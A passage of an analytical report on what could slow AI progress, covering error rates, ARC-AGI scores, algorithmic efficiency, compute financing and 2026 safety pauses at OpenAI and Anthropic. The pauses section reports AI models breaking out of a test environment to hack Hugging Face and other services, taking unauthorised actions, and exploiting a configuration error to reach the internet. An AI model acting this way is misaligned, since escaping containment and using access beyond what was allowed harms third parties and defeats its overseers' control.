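LeCun's argument assumes that the model never notices its mistakes. Models now run the programs they write, see them fail and fix them. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 130 days, which would be impossible if the rate of uncorrected errors were fixed. A milder version of the argument still holds, because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. If a model completes 16-hour tasks half the time and fails at a constant rate per hour, it succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. To reach 99% on an eight-hour task, it would need a 50% horizon of about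 550 hours. That is five more doublings, which would take less than two years at the recent pace. LeCun's argument would be supported if the 99% horizon stayed at a few minutes while the 50% horizon kept growing, and refuted if the 99% horizon reached a full working day.

People who build language models share some of these doubts, as do many surveyed researchers. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

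Anyone who predicts that current methods will level off has to define those methods in advance. Reasoning models, for example, were new in 2024. If every later success counts as a new method, no result could disprove the prediction. Defining current methods by fixed features, such as writing one token at a time and not changing the parameters after release, would make the prediction fair.

### What happened to tests that exposed the limits

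The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When the test came out in March 2025, the best reasoning models solved a few percent of the puzzles. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving 77%.

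ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, comes closer to what the sceptics have in mind. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must learn by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 63% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up.

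Both scores come from the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the right comparison with Opus 5, but the higher one is better evidence of what current methods can do, because developers can ship a harness with the model.

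The gap between the two scores is also relevant to LeCun's complaint that language models have no lasting memory. It suggests that much of what GPT-6 Astra lacked was help keeping track of earlier moves, which ordinary software can provide. But remembering a game for an hour is much easier than learning a job over six months.

Someone who agrees with Patel could reply that companies trained their models on thousands of similar games. This is hard to rule out because companies don't publish their training data. If true, it would make the ARC scores weaker evidence of general ability, but it wouldn't make them evidence of a limit. Current methods passed two tests that they supposedly couldn't pass, one after about a year and the other after about six months.

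A more direct test is whether extra compute still helps. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the ECI. They add that the relationship has looked close to a straight line over many tenfold increases. The line would bend if methods were levelling off, but a recent bend might go unnoticed because developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. The same lack of data affected press reports in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall.

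### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure the supply of better methods through algorithmic efficiency. If developers each year need only a third of the compute they needed the year before to reach the same performance, efficiency is growing threefold a year. Over three years, threefold annual growth is equivalent to having 27 times as much compute, and tenfold growth to having 1,000 times as much.

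Published estimates differ by far more than that. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds growth of about 1.6-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* give results near the low end. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several older estimates and adds a best guess by its author, Anson Ho.

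| Source | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small pretraining runs with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach | Methods at fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
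| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, all training | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how quickly the compute needed to match an older model falls. Developers can reduce that compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. Epoch AI mentions an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but can't produce a new record by itself, so the highest estimates are the least useful for judging whether progress could halt.

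Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures of about three- to fourfold a year and argues that two describe the cost of training a model, while the third describes the cost of running one.

The data are also thin, and a few odd cases can dominate a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, a fivefold gain every month, efficiency would grow about 244 million times in a year. Statistical models avoid such results but depend on assumptions. In one model, Ho assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of Ho's estimate.

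Much of the measured growth may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han combined the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give. The gains apparently overlap, which is another reason to distrust totals calculated by multiplying separate improvements.

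These runs were tiny, at most 1e19 FLOP, and small models probably benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. The Dwarkesh Podcast also notes that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. Most of the better datasets were selected from the same web crawl, so this source of progress could run out along with the supply of text.

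None of these estimates fully captures reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the ECI's recent growth of 14 points a year corresponds to an 8.6-fold increase in compute each year. Epoch AI said in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, most of the improvement came from better methods and data, and Ho's tenfold estimate looks more plausible for that year than 1.6-fold.

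### Gains that appear only in large runs

An efficiency gain may differ in size between small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

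They then trained models of several sizes using the LSTM, the standard design until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which gave models more training text for their size, adds another factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,400, still short of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain that the researchers could explain.

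This makes the supply of new methods look much less steady than a figure such as "threefold a year" implies. Researchers may have made two major changes, which developers then gained more from as they built larger models. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would grow only through small improvements. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress both by limiting compute and by reducing efficiency gains.

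Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple rules. In the usual rule, capability equals the quality of the methods times compute. In an extreme alternative, it equals compute times the smaller of methods and compute. If methods and compute both start at 100 and researchers make the methods ten times better, capability rises tenfold under the usual rule but stays the same under the alternative, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage of the better methods. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way around this limit. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and a long shortage would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

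The evidence for the factor of 352 is weak. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the figure is right only if the trend holds across another 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues say that someone might find better settings for the LSTM, which would narrow the gap.

### What it costs to invent a method

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked up how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. For the others, compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a typical new method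 in 2028 would take 1e24 FLOP, about 1/400 of what GPT-4.5 probably took to train.

Barnett concludes that even strict limits on compute would probably not slow the discovery of methods dramatically. This appears to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues because Barnett counts innovations, while they weight them by their effect. The Transformer is consistent with both results. Its inventors used 4e19 FLOP and a machine with eight chips, yet most of its benefit appeared only in runs hundreds of times larger. Inventing a method can therefore take little compute even if its benefits require a lot.

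Inventing a method also takes more resources than Barnett's figures show, because published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. Those tests are expensive, but developers can't easily skip them. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas can fail at small scale but work at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a researcher who tried it in 2019 might have given up on it.

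### Can AI researchers replace scarce experiments?

If AI systems can do research, a company could soon have the equivalent of ten times as many researchers, but not ten times as many chips. More researchers can save compute by designing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and predicting the result of a large run from small ones. How far this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula, here with equal weights for the two inputs and *s* for the elasticity:

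research output = (½ × compute^((s − 1)/s) + ½ × labour^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1))

In this example, compute and labour both start at 1, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents inside and outside the brackets are both −1, so the sum in brackets is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/10 = 0.55 and output is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the square root of the product of compute and labour. The table shows how much output rises for this and larger increases in labour.

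| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

The three cases are fairly close for a tenfold increase but far apart for a thousandfold one. If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, however much labour is added. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original output. If compute had a weight of only 0.2, it would be five times the original output. The equal weights are an assumption, and nobody has measured the real ones.

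Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if companies buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the two inputs must be easy to substitute. Their 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave an elasticity of 2.58 or −0.10, depending on the model. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

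The two results differ because they use different inputs. The higher one uses compute measured in FLOP, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The lower one uses experiments at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. But the estimate was itself supposed to show whether researchers need experiments at that scale.

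The data can't settle the elasticity either. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, where it was reportedly one to three, and applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments never changed. Even the OpenAI ratio is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, though the ratio and the estimate may rest on different definitions of training. They call the evidence on the elasticity inconclusive and suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

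Some direct evidence comes from an experiment in which METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly. In this case, more AI labour stopped helping because the agents lacked good ideas, before any shortage of chips mattered.

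Tasks that only people can do might also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which AI can't yet do. In its model, better AI leaves fewer of these tasks to people, but people's time limits research as a whole until AI can do them all. The model excludes shortages of compute for experiments by design, so it can't show that AI research will avoid them.

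### Whether AI research can sustain itself

If AI systems improved AI methods fast enough, progress could speed up even without more chips, data or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers and check whether the result is greater than 1:

return on research × extra research productivity per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods

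They calculate the return on research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. For the last number they use 6.5, the ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

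Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rises 9% for each point AI models gain on the index. The estimate is based on a report from Anthropic's engineers that they were about four times as productive with AI after the company's models had gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

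This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, which is disputed. If it grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the return on research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency grows only 2.1-fold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more open to the possibility of acceleration. It cites estimates that the return on research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, which would be enough for progress to accelerate if AI did all the research and compute didn't run short. It describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Epoch AI suggests that such estimates may be too high because they include gains that came from scaling up the Transformer rather than from researchers' work.

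Missing the threshold means AI research can't yet make up for a lasting shortage of chips and people. It wouldn't stop AI progress, since companies are still adding both.

### Why this obstacle is the hardest to rank

The supply of new methods is harder to forecast than the supply of data or memory chips. For those, a forecaster can estimate how much room is left by comparing the text on the web with the size of training sets, or the output of memory factories with orders. Undiscovered methods can't be counted, so the only evidence is how often new methods have appeared in the past, and important ones are rare. If a change as important as the Transformer arrives at random once every four years on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in any given four years. Even a long gap would therefore be weak evidence that ideas had run out.

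Measured efficiency might not reveal the problem either. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of increasingly large Transformers with one later improvement appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency doubles once and then stops improving. A researcher who used the LSTM baseline would keep reporting rapid progress in methods years after people stopped inventing new ones.

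A lack of new methods also overlaps with other obstacles. It is partly a lack of data if most gains come from better data, and partly a lack of compute if most gains appear only in large training runs. An expert who lists data, compute and algorithms separately may therefore be counting one shortage three times.

If several companies' models stopped improving even though compute, data and spending had all grown as planned, the best explanation would be a shortage of new methods. Confirming such a shortage would take at least a year, and a single discovery could end it before then.

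## Money

Investors can change their minds about AI in a week. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in five trading days in November 2026, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Lenders and shareholders act on what they expect AI to earn, so they could stop paying for data centres even while chips, power and data were still available.

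### What companies spend and what AI earns

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on it in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion.

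Anthropic's revenue is public because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares on the stock market. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* summarises the accounts, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds the third quarter. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of the quarterly ones. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

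| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Capex of the largest cloud companies, 2027 | Up to $1,163 billion | Bank forecast |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Company filing, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
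| OpenAI's annualised revenue, November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

In the third quarter, the four large companies spent over $210 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion. The gap is smaller than it looks because about $28 billion of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business, and much of the rest serves other cloud customers, or advertising at Meta and Google. The two AI companies' revenues also aren't quite comparable. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts everything it sells through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales.

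### Where the money comes from

A company's own profits are its cheapest source of money because it doesn't have to convince outsiders that a project will be profitable. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* describes 2026 as the year the largest cloud companies began to rely on outside money, which gets more expensive as they need more of it.

Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its running costs and capex. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

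The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports, citing Epoch AI, that capital spending at the five biggest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year while their operating cash flow was growing only 23%, so the two would be equal around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, capital spending would be 1.4 times operating cash flow a year later and 1.9 times after two years. Outside investors would then have to provide almost half of the spending, or about a trillion dollars a year. According to LaC News24, the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

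Companies can also sell shares. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion this way. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) puts Meta's planned share sale at up to $95 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November from the largest public offering ever.

Suppliers are another source. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC put a further $26 billion into Anthropic when it went public. All of them make AI chips, design them or rent them out. If a chipmaker invests a dollar in a customer and the customer spends it on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by a dollar although no user of AI has paid for anything. The European Central Bank has warned about these circular links, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing': Is AI euphoria ceasing on Wall Street?*

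### Epoch's test case

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how lenders treated an AI company that was still small. In November 2025 Anthropic, with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch could trace nearly that amount in loans.

Lenders committed $34.5 billion for over 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys the chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It must then cover most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Its total exposure is capped at $29 billion.

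The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, and its lenders are repaid last. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Some of that 2.75-percentage-point difference compensates them for being repaid last, so Epoch treats the full difference as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay.

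Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' compute. Lenders agreed to much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue took off, which is good evidence that they will lend against future sales. But the conclusion assumes that AI revenue keeps growing and that suppliers keep offering guarantees. The partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would require up to $690 billion of chip loans. The same level of protection would expose Broadcom to about $580 billion of losses, and it would have to honor its guarantees all at once, during a slump that also hurt its own sales.

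Credit has become more expensive since August. AI companies' bonds have fallen in price since October, and data-centre debt has fallen most, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18% in late November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*.

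Even that rate would have a limited effect, because most of what a borrower pays over a five-year loan is principal. Repaying $100 over five years takes about $23.60 a year at 5.75% and $32.00 at 18%, or 36% more. A lab whose revenue doubles every year could afford that, so the greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any rate.

### How long 70% growth could last

The table starts from $725 billion in 2026 and uses Epoch AI's figure that a trillion dollars is about 3% of US economic output.

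| Year | Capex at 70% growth | Share of today's US economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.23 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.10 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $3.56 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $6.06 trillion | 18% |

The last two rows are unlikely unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Croucher reports that the European Central Bank cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total spending by 2030. If that total starts with 2026, it implies that spending will grow by only about 21% a year. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power companies buy would grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold if spending grew by 70%. Financial forecasters therefore already expect compute growth to slow markedly, even without a crash.

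Whether the spending pays off depends mostly on how long the chips last and how much of each dollar of revenue is left to pay for them:

yearly revenue needed = yearly cost of wear and ageing ÷ margin

If spending grows 70% a year, companies will spend about $4.05 trillion from 2026 to 2028. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centres that last 7 to 40 years. If the other companies do the same and the data centres last 20 years, the investment costs about $510 billion a year over its useful life. If half of revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs, the owners need about $1 trillion of revenue a year by 2029 to cover that cost. If the servers and networking equipment last only three years, they need $1.9 trillion. Neither revenue figure includes interest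 or profit.

Anthropic and OpenAI were earning about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. To cover the whole bill alone, they would have to more than double their revenue every year until 2029 if chips last six years, and nearly triple it if chips last three. Other cloud customers and advertisers will pay part of the bill, so these rates are upper limits on the growth the two companies need.

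### What could make investors stop

Fintech Brainfood compares AI laboratories to American homeowners before 2008, who planned to keep refinancing their mortgages as their houses rose in value. A slowdown in house price growth was enough to make this plan fail. OpenAI similarly pays for compute by raising money at ever higher valuations.

The comparison fits OpenAI rather well. It has promised to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. That is about $190 billion a year from 2027, nearly four times its annualised revenue. According to Hindustan Times, that revenue stayed flat in October and November and ended almost 20% below the company's own forecast. OpenAI also cut back its latest funding round. Oracle and Nvidia count on OpenAI as a customer, so its difficulties would quickly hurt them too.

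Falling prices for AI services could have the same effect. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) notes that one recent model costs half as much as two others in its range. If prices halve every year, customers have to double their usage each year to keep revenue level. So far they have used far more than that, but a company that has already automated its invoices has no reason to process more of them when the price falls.

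The risk that chips lose their value quickly is a lesser concern at present. Owners would lose money if new chips made their old ones worthless within three years, but rents rose in 2026 even for six-year-old chips. Rents could fall quickly once the chip shortage ends.

### Why the money might keep coming

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from more than 140% the quarter before. If sustained, the slower rate would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. The company's operating loss was only $567 million. The net loss in the headlines, $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, came mostly from an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable.

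Both laboratories could also survive for some time without raising new money. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November. Its commitments are $69.8 billion within a year but about $895 billion in total, so it will need much more revenue later. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate of $10.9 billion per quarter, but not its computing commitments.

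Share prices are weak evidence about this either way. Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83, fell below $74 within a week and were 45% above the offer price by early December, though its models and customers did not change that much in a fortnight.

A fall in investment would also take time to affect progress, because the chips already installed would keep working. Suppose the computing power that companies buy has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending then stays flat while chips provide 30% more computing power per dollar, total installed computing power still grows about 1.8-fold in the next year. If spending halves, it grows about 1.4-fold, ignoring chips that wear out. Solvent companies could also rent chips cheaply from bankrupt ones. A fall in investment could cause a severe slowdown, but it would probably not halt progress unless it lasted for years.

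### Telling a lack of money from a lack of chips

The Information, reporting on a panel with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Both can be true, because the three companies on the panel must borrow heavily to buy the chips they rent out, while Microsoft can pay from its own cash.

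Financial trouble can take two forms. Customers may spend less than companies hoped, or lenders may withdraw even though customers still want to buy more. Anyone ranking the obstacles needs to separate the two to tell which limit is binding.

| Sign | Customers disappoint | Lenders withdraw | Chips or power run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for existing chips | Falls | Rises or holds | Rises |
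| Waiting time for new chips and turbines | Shortens | Shortens | Lengthens |
| Borrowing costs of AI companies | Rise after sales weaken | Rise first | Change little |
| Why capex misses its target | Cancelled orders | Postponed projects | Late deliveries |

Waiting times are the most useful sign because they shorten in both kinds of financial trouble, while rents can rise whether lenders or chip factories are the cause. FXStreet (2026) suggests also looking at suppliers, who can charge more in a real shortage but earn nothing from a cancelled project. In early September it found that the shares of five companies in the power business had fallen about 24% on average from their peaks. That is an early warning at most, because share prices reflect expected orders and the turbine backlog was still years long.

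The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record highs. But Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside capacity arrived late, Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year, and memory makers have sold much of next year's output. The main constraint is probably already money for indebted companies that rent out chips, but still chip supply for the largest buyers.

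Capital spending forecasts for 2027 are the next thing to check. In October the large cloud companies still promised big increases. If two or more of them cut those plans without blaming late deliveries, and waiting times for memory shortened in the same months, that would mean money had become a tighter limit than supply for them too. The effect on compute would come later, since much of the equipment due in 2027 is already on order.

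## Deliberate stops: safety pauses, laws and local opposition

Estimates of the supply of chips, power, data and money don't account for deliberate stops. A company with enough of all four can still decide not to train its next model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the second half of 2026. Governments, or people who live near a planned data centre, can also stop a company that wants to continue.

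### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, new product features | Several weeks | Other training, existing products |
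| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November | Development of later models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research, products |

OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune. OpenAI first cut off research models that could run code or reach the internet, then let each project resume once it met new security rules, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might cross the highest cyber-risk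 threshold in its own safety rules. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra within a week.

Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions in tests deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

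OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. OpenAI didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks outsiders could have believed training was still paused.

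In the same month, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said Anthropic wanted more time to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

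As of early December, OpenAI is training again and Anthropic's delay continues. Neither company has announced a general stop, but people at both have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratory or halting training of more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

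### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days. If all its progress had stopped on those days, it would have lost about one point on the ECI at the recent trend of 14 points a year. A six-week stop would mean a loss of 1.6 points. Both losses are smaller than the error on a typical score, so the index can't be used to tell whether the pauses slowed progress. The real losses are probably smaller, since most research carried on. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set a new record, ten weeks after announcing its first pause.

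Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but produces a better model.

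Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the late training run if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research, because the wait would apply to every new model. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

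Permanent safeguards could cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it watches. If that applied to all of a company's compute, and its compute grew fourfold a year, the monitoring would delay the company by about seven weeks. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so its own delay is shorter.

Customers who expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited at most seven weeks for GPT-6.2. None of this amounts to a visible slowdown.

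### What a coordinated slowdown would need

A single company can pause whenever its managers decide to, and it can restart just as easily. But its competitors keep working, and one of them may soon take the lead. To slow the whole field, companies have to agree on what to measure, what limit to set and who checks compliance.

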